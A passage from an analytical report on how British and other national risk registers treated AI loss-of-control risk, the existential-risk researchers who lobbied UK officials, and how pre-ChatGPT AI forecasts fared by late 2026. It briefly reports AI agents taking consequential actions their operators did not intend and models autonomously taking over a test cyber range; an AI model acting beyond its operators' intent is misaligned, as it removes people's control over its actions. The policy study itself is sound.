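| Likelihood | Data for accidents, or intent and capability for attacks | No past cases, and no human attacker to assess |
| Impact | Enough harm to matter nationally | Pass, up to the ceiling |

The scenario fails on timing, which was the right judgment given the evidence in 2019. AI systems could not do anything like this by 2021. Planners who had spent those two years rehearsing for a rogue AI would have had less time to prepare for the COVID-19 pandemic.

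If officials had waived the rule on timing, they would still have had to settle which department was responsible for AI. Lead departments are also responsible for identifying serious risks in their own areas, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). This puts experts in charge of subjects they know, such as floods or animal diseases. It works less well for a danger that starts in a private laboratory, spreads through computer networks and damages the electricity supply, because each department could reasonably expect another to propose it for the register.

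The worst-case rule would have changed the subject of the scenario the most. Planners discount extreme versions of a risk to avoid spending money on implausible scenarios. This removes only a small part of the problem for a flood, but for loss of control it removes the outcome that worries people most. What remains looks like a large cyberattack or a power cut, and because both were already on the register, officials might have decided they didn't need a separate entry.

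That decision is defensible, because a hospital without electricity needs a generator whatever caused the failure. But a plan for power cuts, like the general preparations of the EU and the UN, would not give anyone the technical knowledge or legal powers to stop an AI system that was causing them.

### The arithmetic of a short horizon

Even unlikely risks could qualify for the register. In 2017 the Cabinet Office included accidents and natural hazards with at least a 1 in 20,000 (0.005 per cent) chance of occurring in five years. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year amounts to about 0.5 per cent over five years, or 100 times that threshold.

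The length of the period still affects how serious a risk looks. If a risk has a constant annual probability *p*, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this formula to two illustrative risks, neither of which is an estimate for AI. One is constant at 0.1 per cent a year, and the other is zero for ten years and 1 per cent a year after that.

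| Period | Constant risk of 0.1% a year | No risk for ten years, then 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2% | 0% |
| 5 years | 0.5% | 0% |
| 25 years | 2.5% | 14% |

On the scale that officials adopted in 2023, the constant risk would fall in the lowest of five likelihood bands over two years, the second-lowest over five years and the middle band over 25. Over a short horizon it would appear small, while the second risk would not appear at all, although the second is the larger of the two over 25 years.

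Loss of control is more like the second risk, because it depends on systems that did not exist when officials wrote these registers. A short-term assessment of such a danger can be accurate and still give no warning until there is little time to prepare.

The time needed to prepare for a risk is a better guide to how far ahead a register should look than the precision of its scores. Officials already planned this way for floods. The 2017 register looked five years ahead, but it described a six-year programme of flood defences in England and a ten-year programme in Scotland. Alignment research could also take many years, which would have justified looking further ahead for AI, even though the scores would have been less reliable because nobody can precisely estimate the chance of an AI disaster in 25 years' time.

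### Other countries' assessments

The US Department of Homeland Security published a summary of its *Strategic National Risk Assessment* in 2011. It covered 23 types of event, including hurricanes, dam failures, pandemics and two kinds of cyberattack. Officials included only events with a distinct beginning and end, and excluded social, economic and environmental trends. AI was not on the list. The department updated the assessment in 2015 but still built it around separate events. American and British planners had adopted much the same rule, and in both countries it left AI out.

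The Dutch assessments also used scenarios that might occur within about five years. The analysts, who came from a network of research institutes, treated new technology mainly as a possible influence on the other risks.

Switzerland's civil protection office used a long horizon, estimating how often a natural or technical disaster would recur even if the answer was once in many centuries. Its 2020 assessment covered 44 hazards, including earthquakes, power shortages and mobile network failures, but still left out AI. Swiss officials could estimate the frequency of a large earthquake from geological evidence, but no such record exists for AI.

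Ireland came closest to being an exception. Its annual assessment, which the prime minister's department has published since 2014, covers strategic risks to the country, including gradual changes, as well as emergencies. AI appeared under disruptive technology, but mostly as a challenge for jobs and skills. New Zealand kept its register classified, so outsiders could not check whether it included AI.

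Boyd and Wilson, the New Zealand researchers who counted the UN's references to existential risk, examined national risk assessments in a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. Their main criticisms were that governments seldom justified the assumptions behind their rankings and omitted almost all the largest risks. Using a sample of risks, they showed that the ranking can change with the time horizon, the choice of scenario and the weight given to future harm. The omitted risks still looked important when they discounted the future heavily and counted only people alive at the time.

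Boyd and Wilson's first complaint is hard to answer because the choice between two years and 25 is partly a judgement about what government is for, yet registers present it as a technical detail. Their second depends on having some probability for each catastrophe, and for AI that has to come from expert opinion, which varies widely. Their response to uncertainty was to involve more experts and the public, which would make the assumptions more legitimate but not necessarily more accurate.

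### The American law of December 2022

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 23 December 2022. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters had introduced the act that June, so ChatGPT's release in November did not prompt it.

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. It covered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. It also required a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophe.

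Legislators had removed three of the obstacles in the British method: the short horizon, the need for a department to volunteer and the exclusion of extreme outcomes. But they could not supply the missing evidence. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in October 2024 by a RAND team led by Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan, examined six threats, including AI. The team thought the risk from AI was increasing but was very unsure how large it was. It described AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely, but also recognised that people might lose their power to direct events.

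This was much more than any earlier American risk assessment had contained on the subject. But ten years is a long time to wait for the next one, given that only four years passed between AlphaGo's victory and GPT-3.

### The UK calls AI a chronic risk

British officials finished a new National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They introduced a distinction between acute risks, which are separate events that may require an emergency response, and chronic risks, which gradually erode the economy, society or national security, and then removed the chronic risks from the assessment. The House of Lords inquiry into risk planning helped shape their wider review of the method.

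The public register based on this assessment came out in August 2023. It scored 89 acute risks, none of them AI. Officials discussed AI separately, as an example of a chronic risk, in a short passage on its opportunities, "a range of potential risks" and the government's plans. The plans included a global summit on AI safety and a central team to monitor AI risks. Officials named two possible harms, disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness, but did not mention loss of control.

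AI had appeared in the 2020 edition of the register, but officials had never scored it. Tech Monitor was therefore wrong to report that AI was featuring in the register for the first time. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, reported for Civil Service World that the government had dropped AI along with climate change, but there was no AI assessment to drop.

The new category affects how government prepares for a risk. For an acute risk, officials write a worst-case scenario, score it and list what responders would need, and local planners can then use the result. Chronic risks normally lead to changes in policy, such as new laws, research or spending. That suits many of AI's effects, because retraining workers and regulating the use of personal data are jobs for ordinary government that an emergency committee would do badly.

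A sudden loss of control over AI would be an acute risk, not a chronic one, because officials define acute risks as separate events that demand a fast response. In 2023 they wrote that AI's implications spanned "chronic and acute risks". They already treated climate change as a chronic risk and the floods it worsens as acute risks with their own scenarios. They could likewise have kept advances in AI as a chronic risk and added an AI accident to the acute list.

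### The Chronic Risks Analysis and the 2026 register

The separate process for chronic risks took two years to produce a public document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, from biodiversity loss to fraud. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that traditional estimates of probability and impact worked poorly for long-lasting problems, so they gathered evidence on each risk, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. The analysis therefore gives no scores for comparing AI with a pandemic or a flood.

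The entry on AI concentrates on the most advanced general-purpose systems. It covers biased decisions, the use of personal data to train AI, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks and the possible design of biological weapons. It also warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, and that an arms race would make international agreement harder. The specific dangers it lists are all forms of misuse, ordinary malfunction or social disruption, and it does not mention loss of control.

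This method didn't require anyone to supply a likelihood, so officials might have been expected to go further with it than with a matrix. The guidance for readers who want to run their own workshops tells them not to reject ideas as too improbable, but also to steer the discussion away from "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mixture. That is sound advice for most subjects, but for an existential risk it discourages discussion of the outcome in question.

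The analysis also carries less weight than the register. Its proposed remedies are examples of what governments do or might do, and officials state that they may not represent current policy. For AI, the examples include testing by the AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, and a new laboratory for AI security research. The government is therefore acting on AI through programmes with their own staff, but because AI is classed as a chronic risk, no council or emergency service has to plan for an AI emergency.

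In February 2026 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next national register would include loss of control. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept all its risks under review, that AI was already a chronic risk, and that the science department had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not say whether the next national register would include loss of control, what the department's scenarios contained, or who would act on them.

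The next edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. According to Defence Online (2026), it added seven risks, including election interference, a large digital failure like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and the police. Ministers presented AI as one reason cyberattacks were becoming more sophisticated and more common. The digital failure is the closest of these risks to the worked example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario that stops communications, transport, emergency services and financial systems, and could have a catastrophic impact. This scenario would help planners cope with the damage from a rogue AI, but it is not a plan for regaining control of one.

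The Cabinet Office's progress report on resilience, published the same day, still listed AI under longer-term challenges and discussed jobs, deepfakes and trust in institutions. Eight weeks later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament that several AI agents had taken consequential actions that summer that their operators had not intended. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

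## Existential-risk researchers and UK government planning, 2020 to 2022

A small group of researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and London urged British officials to plan for global catastrophes at a time when those officials were leaving AI out of the National Risk Register. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), the fullest statement of their case, called for the government to monitor AI's progress, fund alignment research and appoint a chief risk officer. By the end of 2022 ministers had stated in writing that they took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously, and had extended the period covered by the classified risk assessment, but they had not appointed the risk officer or set up an independent body to check on them.

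### The researchers and their funders

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in March 2020, the month of Britain's first lockdown. Nick Bostrom directed the institute. In Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had worked on the same risks since 2012. Its founders included the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who had both worked in government, set up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, to bring such researchers together with policymakers.

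The campaign also had a presence in Parliament. Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in 2017, according to *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton, 2021). Such groups have no powers, but they give outsiders regular contact with MPs and peers. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant who ran the group, says in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review* (2025) that it started with about £30,000. Its membership grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021.

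Much of the money came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor was Tallinn, had given CLTR more than $2.8 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. CLTR also received over £1 million from a private foundation interested in impact investing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave the parliamentary group more than $250,000, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

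*May 2021* (2021), a report by the grant-maker EA Funds, explains why it gave CLTR $100,000 that April. The fund managers liked CLTR's contacts but worried that research on the long-term future might not produce enough specific policy advice for CLTR to pass on. *Future Proof*, which included costed recommendations, appeared two months after the grant.

Covid-19 cost the government more than £300 billion in 2020. The 2017 risk register had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, and the pandemic plan did not include a lockdown. Ord and colleagues saw an opportunity in the public's new interest in prevention, which they compared to an immune response that would fade with time. They wanted the government to create lasting institutions before it faded, and to prepare for more than a repeat of the last disaster.

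### The numbers in Future Proof

*Future Proof* defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with a global reach, including both existential risks and catastrophes that might kill a tenth of humanity. Its one headline probability came from *The Precipice*, in which Ord, a co-author of the report, estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He reached these figures by weighing the arguments rather than running a model, and *Future Proof* left out his warning that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

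The report also stated that "hundreds of scientists" had given a median date of 2040 for human-level AI. It did not name the survey, but the date matches the one by Müller and Bostrom that the White House had cited in 2016. A larger 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues had pointed to about 2061, though the two surveys asked different questions. The report's summary acknowledged "widespread debate and uncertainty", but the AI chapter gave only the 2040 date and did not show how much such estimates varied.

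### Proposals for AI

Three researchers contributed to the AI chapter: Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of Oxford and Jade Leung, who worked for OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. They covered misuse, accidents and gradual changes to society, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. They added that a human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" would be an extreme risk too. They praised the government for setting up several AI bodies, but said it spent very little on the full range of dangers that safety researchers worried about. They made five recommendations:

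- **Monitoring (£600,000 a year).** The government should develop its own measures of AI's progress and effects, either in a new body or an existing one, and fund research on forecasting both.
- **Expertise (£1.5 million a year).** A fellowship modelled on TechCongress, an American scheme, should place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service. Departments should also create technical posts.
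- **Nuclear weapons.** The UK should commit to keeping AI out of the systems that command and control nuclear forces, and seek an international agreement to do the same.
- **Stress tests (£200,000 a year).** Specialists should try to break the government's AI systems at every stage from development to retirement.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The Ministry of Defence should replace its definition, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No system in development could do this, so the definition excluded the weapons that other countries wanted to discuss.

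Most of these dealt with AI that already existed or soon would. Haydn Belfield of CSER made the proposal most relevant to loss of control in a separate chapter on research. He asked for more public money for four subjects: aligning AI systems with what people intend, making them reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding their internal workings, and checking that they are safe enough for high-stakes use. He did not cost this research, but he did ask for £35 million a year to give safety researchers and socially useful projects free computing power, because universities could not afford what the large laboratories had. That was about two-thirds of the total for all the costed proposals in the report, which came to roughly £53 million a year.

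The proposals did not include binding safety rules for private AI laboratories or an emergency plan in case one of them lost control of a system. Leaving these out made the package cheap and uncontroversial, but a government could have adopted all of it and still had no power to stop a dangerous project.

### A chief risk officer and three lines of defence

Hilton, also a CSER affiliate, contributed the chapter on risk management. Its main proposal, which Ord had set out in an earlier paper, was to adopt the "three lines of defence" that banks and other companies use to separate the people who manage a risk from those who check on them. The proposal would have cost £8.3 million a year.

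| Line | Who | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Units of two to six civil servants in departments | Manage particular extreme risks day to day |
| Oversight | A chief risk officer with a new office | Assign each risk to a minister and check that the plans are good enough |
| Audit | An independent National Extreme Risks Institute | Assess the risks afresh, test departments' plans and report to Parliament |

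A chief risk officer could have decided which department was responsible for planning for an AI accident, and the institute could have pointed out if none was. But an official would have struggled to hold ministers to account without strong support from the prime minister. Because a new structure might become isolated from the rest of government, the paper proposed a committee to connect its parts. It also offered a lighter option, in which the National Audit Office would take on the institute's auditing, though without its specialist knowledge.

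Two other proposals would have made it easier to justify spending on distant risks. The Treasury discounts future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year, so £100 of benefit in 30 years counts as about £36 today. *Future Proof* recommended a lower rate that would not discount a benefit merely because it comes later. It also asked for an £800,000 team to run regular disaster exercises. The suggested scenarios were a cyberattack, the failure of cloud providers, a released virus and a long internet outage, but not an AI system out of control.

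### The case for the resilience strategy

Early in 2022, while the Cabinet Office was preparing the National Resilience Strategy, the same network restated its case in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a short paper from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Ord and Mercer wrote it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director. They were more definite about the NSRA than *Future Proof* had been, asking officials to look "well beyond two years" ahead. They also repeated the call for three lines of defence and suggested annual meetings between chief risk officers from different countries.

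The paper said less about how to respond to AI. It warned that human-level AI could have globally catastrophic consequences if developers failed to align it, but proposed only better monitoring and more technical staff. It dropped the nuclear commitment and the alignment research. A short paper for emergency planners had to be selective, but alignment research was the work most relevant to the danger the paper described.

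CSER researchers also gave evidence to the House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, whose members later recommended a chief risk officer. Ministers therefore heard similar advice from Oxford, Cambridge, a think tank and Parliament, but much of it came from the same few people.

### From proposals to official text

The Integrated Review of March 2021, the government's strategy for defence and foreign policy, came out three months before *Future Proof*. In it, ministers promised a resilience strategy that would cover "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events" and confirmed an external review of the NSRA. Ord and his colleagues welcomed this but found the document "surprisingly light on AI".

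Ministers went much further that September in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*. They wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unpredictable changes it would bring. In an earlier passage, they acknowledged that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and that researchers have often predicted that it was about 20 years away. They then took the "firm stance" that the government should watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer development in a "human-aligned direction". The US National Intelligence Council had mentioned runaway AI only in passing that spring.

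Two of the strategy's actions followed from this. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI risks. Officials were also to work with security agencies, the armed forces and leading researchers to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither action had a budget or a deadline. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh praised the strategy in a joint statement and said the government must fund its commitments in the coming Spending Review.

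The government published its resilience strategy in December 2022 as the Resilience Framework. Dowden (2022), in *2022 Statement on the Publication of Resilience Framework*, told MPs that it fulfilled the Integrated Review's commitment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, welcomed a new head of resilience, an annual statement to Parliament and a promise of clear ownership for every risk, including catastrophic ones. The Centre regretted that the Framework did not mention three lines of defence or a chief risk officer, and that it did not give extreme risks from AI more prominence.

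In the table, "adopted" means that officials committed themselves to the measure, and "echoed" means that they took up the subject but promised less.

| Proposal | Official text by the end of 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor AI's progress | AI strategy promises "more precise and timely" monitoring | Adopted, without a stated budget |
| Bring in AI experts | AI strategy promises to evaluate the government's expertise | Echoed |
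| Free computing for safety research | AI strategy promises to evaluate research infrastructure | Echoed |
| Fund alignment research | AI strategy says that research on AI theory will support safety | Echoed |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Ministry of Defence promises human political control, but does not exclude AI | Echoed |
| Look further ahead in the NSRA | Five years instead of two for some risks | Adopted in part |
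| Give every risk an owner | Promised in the Framework | Adopted |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | Put off until wider reforms, then missing from the Framework | Deferred |
| Set up an independent institute | No commitment | Absent |

Officials mostly accepted proposals that left existing departments in charge, but the two that would have let somebody else judge those departments made no progress. In its reply to the Lords committee, the UK Government said the idea of a chief risk officer would "fold into a wider program of reform". By the time the Framework came out, the government had reorganised its own staff, with one unit for preparedness and another for crises. The head of resilience might have become something like a risk officer, but CLTR thought this would require clear oversight powers and a reporting line outside government.

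The government also soon decided how to class AI in the new system, and in January 2023 a minister told the Lords that AI was a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

### Influence and coincidence

*Future Proof* cannot have caused the Integrated Review, which came first. People involved in the paper may have contributed to the review in other ways. Ord had already advised the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, and Hilton counts the review's promise to re-examine risk assessment among the parliamentary group's successes. But the government had just been caught unprepared by a pandemic and would probably have re-examined its risk assessment anyway. Brian and Hilton (2021), who were on the group's staff, acknowledge in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* that there is no benefit in pushing for things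 that will happen regardless.

The case for influence is stronger for the sentence on AGI, which appeared three months after *Future Proof* in a strategy that also addressed monitoring, expertise and computing power. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the passages on AGI do not credit the report. There is better evidence that officials were reading the wider field. To show that the concern was not confined to the fringes, they linked to *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article by Stuart Russell, who had briefed JASON, and Allan Dafoe, who later led research on AI governance at Ord's institute. In July 2021 the minister Penny Mordaunt had said that the government needed to "follow and understand" the institute's work on humanity's prospects against AI and other dangers.

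Nobody can separate the researchers' contribution to the Resilience Framework from everyone else's. The UK Government said it was considering the Lords committee's findings alongside a National Audit Office report and an internal review of crisis management, and was waiting for the Covid-19 inquiry. The longer horizon was also a smaller gain for the researchers than it seemed, because it partly restored the one in use until 2017.

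The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had its clearest documented success in December 2022, when, by its own account, a report on updating the Integrated Review cited its evidence in paragraph 7. When the government published its own update in 2023, CLTR complained that the update no longer mentioned low-probability, catastrophic events.

### Objections to the researchers' role

In December 2021 two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of Ord's institute and Luke Kemp of CSER, sharply criticised it in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk depended too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which values a vast, technologically advanced future and judges present dangers by whether they threaten it. Few people share this outlook, they wrote, so a small, unrepresentative group should not decide for everyone which risks matter most. They wanted the field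 to include a wider range of people and theories, and to let the public deliberate about acceptable risks.

*Future Proof* is partly open to this criticism. It concentrated on biological threats and AI, and it recommended more funding for research at its authors' own institutions. Stokes, who co-founded the parliamentary group, and Hilton, who ran it, both helped with the report. But its practical proposals do not depend on a belief that humanity has a great future ahead. Someone who cares only about people alive today would also want officials to monitor AI and keep it away from nuclear weapons. The proposed institute would have answered to Parliament, which is more democratic than leaving the choice of risks to a classified process. The field also had some room for dissent, since *Future Proof* recommended a paper on foresight that Kemp had co-written.

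Journalists later focused on funding. Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, reported that people linked to effective altruism had gained influence over the prime minister's AI policy. Critics feared that these people were drawing attention away from present harms, such as bias, and serving the interests of large AI companies. The earlier campaign gave the critics some grounds for concern. One wealthy donor's fund supported both CLTR and the parliamentary group, and an OpenAI employee helped write an AI chapter that proposed no binding duties for companies like OpenAI.

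The funding helps explain why these researchers got a hearing when others did not. It is not evidence that they were wrong, and their arguments were public enough for opponents to answer. They also called for more expertise inside government, which was a partial remedy for the influence of funding, because officials who understand AI depend less on advice from companies and donor-funded think tanks.

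The doubts about the numbers are well founded. Nobody can check a one in six chance of existential catastrophe against past cases, and other careful forecasters have disagreed. Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting methods *Future Proof* recommended, ran a tournament on such questions with colleagues in 2022. The median specialist in AI risk gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Extinction is a narrower outcome than Ord's existential catastrophe, but this does not explain the whole gap between his estimate and theirs.

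The disagreement matters much less for the risk register than for deciding how much to spend. If the superforecasters' risk were spread evenly up to 2100, it would come to about 0.024 per cent over five years, nearly five times the 2017 register's threshold for accidents and natural hazards. Ord's one in ten for AI, spread the same way, would be about 100 times the threshold. An even spread is unrealistic, so this does not prove that AI belonged in the 2017 register, but it shows that a government could reject Ord's estimate and still have reason to prepare.

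### After the 2023 register

The 2023 National Risk Register was the first based on the new assessment. In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) praised the register's openness and longer horizon, then listed ten areas for improvement, starting with AI's absence from the acute risks. It said that AI could make accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation worse. These examples were more cautious than the warning CLTR's founders had given two years earlier about non-aligned human-level AI. CLTR also wanted the register to name the team responsible for each risk, and asked officials to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years.

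Its comments on pandemics suggest that the problem went beyond AI. The register's worst case still used a 2.5 per cent fatality rate from a 2011 influenza plan, although the government's modelling group had said in 2018 that it could not rule out a higher rate. If planners stayed this close to old figures after Covid-19, they were unlikely to develop a scenario for a danger that had never occurred.

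After the government reported on its progress that December, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still asking for a chief risk officer and an independent institute. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the risk officer "has not happened". Funders continued to support the think tank, and Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) records a grant to it of £4 million over three years.

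The parliamentary group lost its registration in March 2024, when its only staff member had to stop work, and did not resume events until November 2025. It never published its inquiry into long-term policymaking. In his December 2025 review, Hilton judged that the UK had made "incremental, although not transformative" changes to how it handled extreme risks, but allowed that some improvements might be hidden from the public. He had expected the group's achievements to fade without its attention, but found that other organisations had carried on the work. He was proud of the results, but thought that campaigning on specific risks might have achieved more than trying to improve government in general.

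## How the forecasts compare with what happened after ChatGPT

Most of the official forecasts run to 2035 or later, but by December 2026 events had shown whether some of them were right. Officials correctly expected that companies would build the leading systems, that AI would change cyberattacks and propaganda, and that the United States and China would compete over AI. Their main mistake was to assume that AI could become general only through methods not yet invented. Their predictions of when AGI would arrive were little worse than those of the researchers they consulted.

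### The scoring rule and the scores

The table covers twelve claims about how AI would develop, all published before ChatGPT. Whatever its horizon, a claim counts as "right" if events have already confirmed it and "wrong" if they have already contradicted it. It counts as "too early to tell" if the verdict depends on what happens before the horizon, and "too vague to score" if two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the verdict.

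Some of the writers might object to this comparison. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* says that the goal was "not to offer a specific prediction" of 2040. Bentley's essay was one of four opinion pieces in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), so his claim is not the Parliament's. The number of correct forecasts is not a success rate, because a different selection would produce a different tally.

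| Claim | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAS: vehicles, small drones and humanoid robots will operate by themselves | 2015 | About 2025 | Driverless taxis in several US cities; humanoids in a few workplaces | Right for vehicles and drones, too vague for humanoids |
| White House: machines will match or beat people at more and more tasks | 2016 | 2036 | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Right |
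| White House: broad human-level intelligence is "very unlikely" | 2016 | 2036 | No agreed AGI; some laboratory founders expect it by 2029 | Too early to tell |
| White House: companies will be the main engine of progress | 2016 | None | Companies build all the leading systems | Right |
| White House: automation will hurt lower-wage jobs most | 2016 | 2026 to 2036 | Early effects on programmers as well as call-centre staff | Too early to tell |
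| White House: AI will play a growing part in cyber attack and defence | 2016 | None | AI takes over hardened test networks unaided | Right |
| STOA (Bentley): each kind of problem needs a newly designed solution | 2018 | None | One model can write, program and prove theorems | Wrong |
| STOA (Boucher): extreme scenarios would need "immense paradigm shifts" | 2019 | None | No agreed test of what counts as a shift | Too vague to score |
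| National Intelligence Council: AI will benefit almost every aspect of life | 2021 | 2040 | Very wide use, disputed benefits | Too vague to score |
| National Intelligence Council: many organisations will have tools such as deepfakes to promote a narrative | 2021 | 2040 | Election campaigns and foreign operators use AI | Right |
| National Intelligence Council: US-China rivalry will shape the technology race | 2021 | 2040 | It dominates American policy on AI | Right |
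| National Intelligence Council: runaway AI is a "low-probability" event | 2021 | None | Some worrying incidents, no catastrophe | Too vague to score |

### Companies and their systems

In 2016, when the federal government was spending about $1.2 billion a year on unclassified AI research, the Executive Office of the President called the private sector "the main engine of progress on AI". That was a safe forecast, but the gap between private and federal spending has since become enormous. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), though not all of it is for AI. In 2019 Boucher likewise expected large international companies to own any advanced AI that ran transport or security.

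The forecast that machines would overtake people at more tasks was also safe, and later results went far beyond the examples officials gave. They cited an image-recognition contest in which the best error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against 5 per cent for people. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Two months later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

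AI also does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led, under human supervision, 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

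In 2016 the White House doubted that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" by improving itself. Events so far are closer to the gradual improvement that officials thought plausible, because people still direct the work. But a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is fast for a gradual process.

### Cyberattacks, propaganda and rivalry

Officials' forecasts were best on misuse. In 2016 the White House expected AI to play an increasing role in both offensive and defensive cyber operations. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network, in which it had planted no weaknesses. The institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models took over the network in every completed run, one of them at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network,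 and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a real company's network might be harder to take over. But no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

The White House had emphasised that automation could make security much cheaper, but automation also lowers attackers' costs. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January (Hansard, 2026), Baroness Foster cited a Chinese state-sponsored attack that used Anthropic's model, in which the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tasks by itself.

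On propaganda, the National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 that many companies and organisations would have tools such as deepfakes to "advance a particular narrative". Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026) reported that campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024.

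The council also suggested that synthetic media could destabilise societies on a scale that "dwarfs current disinformation challenges". There is less evidence for this. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes AI-written comments from the Iranian operation that seemed to attract little attention, though some of the Russian operation's claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

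The council was right about great-power rivalry and about relations between governments and companies, whose interests it said "do not naturally align". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026) reports that President Trump accepted the idea of guardrails on AI provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

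The council wrote less in its technology chapter about what American dominance would mean for allies. In an earlier Lords debate on 8 January (Hansard, 2026), Baroness Kidron warned that sensitive British departments could no longer credibly switch away from their American suppliers.

### Jobs

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs over the next decade or two. The range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. For comparison, shrinking and closing businesses were already destroying about 6 per cent of American jobs every three months, and other businesses were creating slightly more.

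White House officials were more specific about who would suffer, saying that research consistently pointed to lower-paid, less-educated workers. The shorter of their two forecast periods ended in December 2026, and the early evidence is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The most exposed occupations included customer service, which seems to fit the forecast, but also software development, which is well paid.

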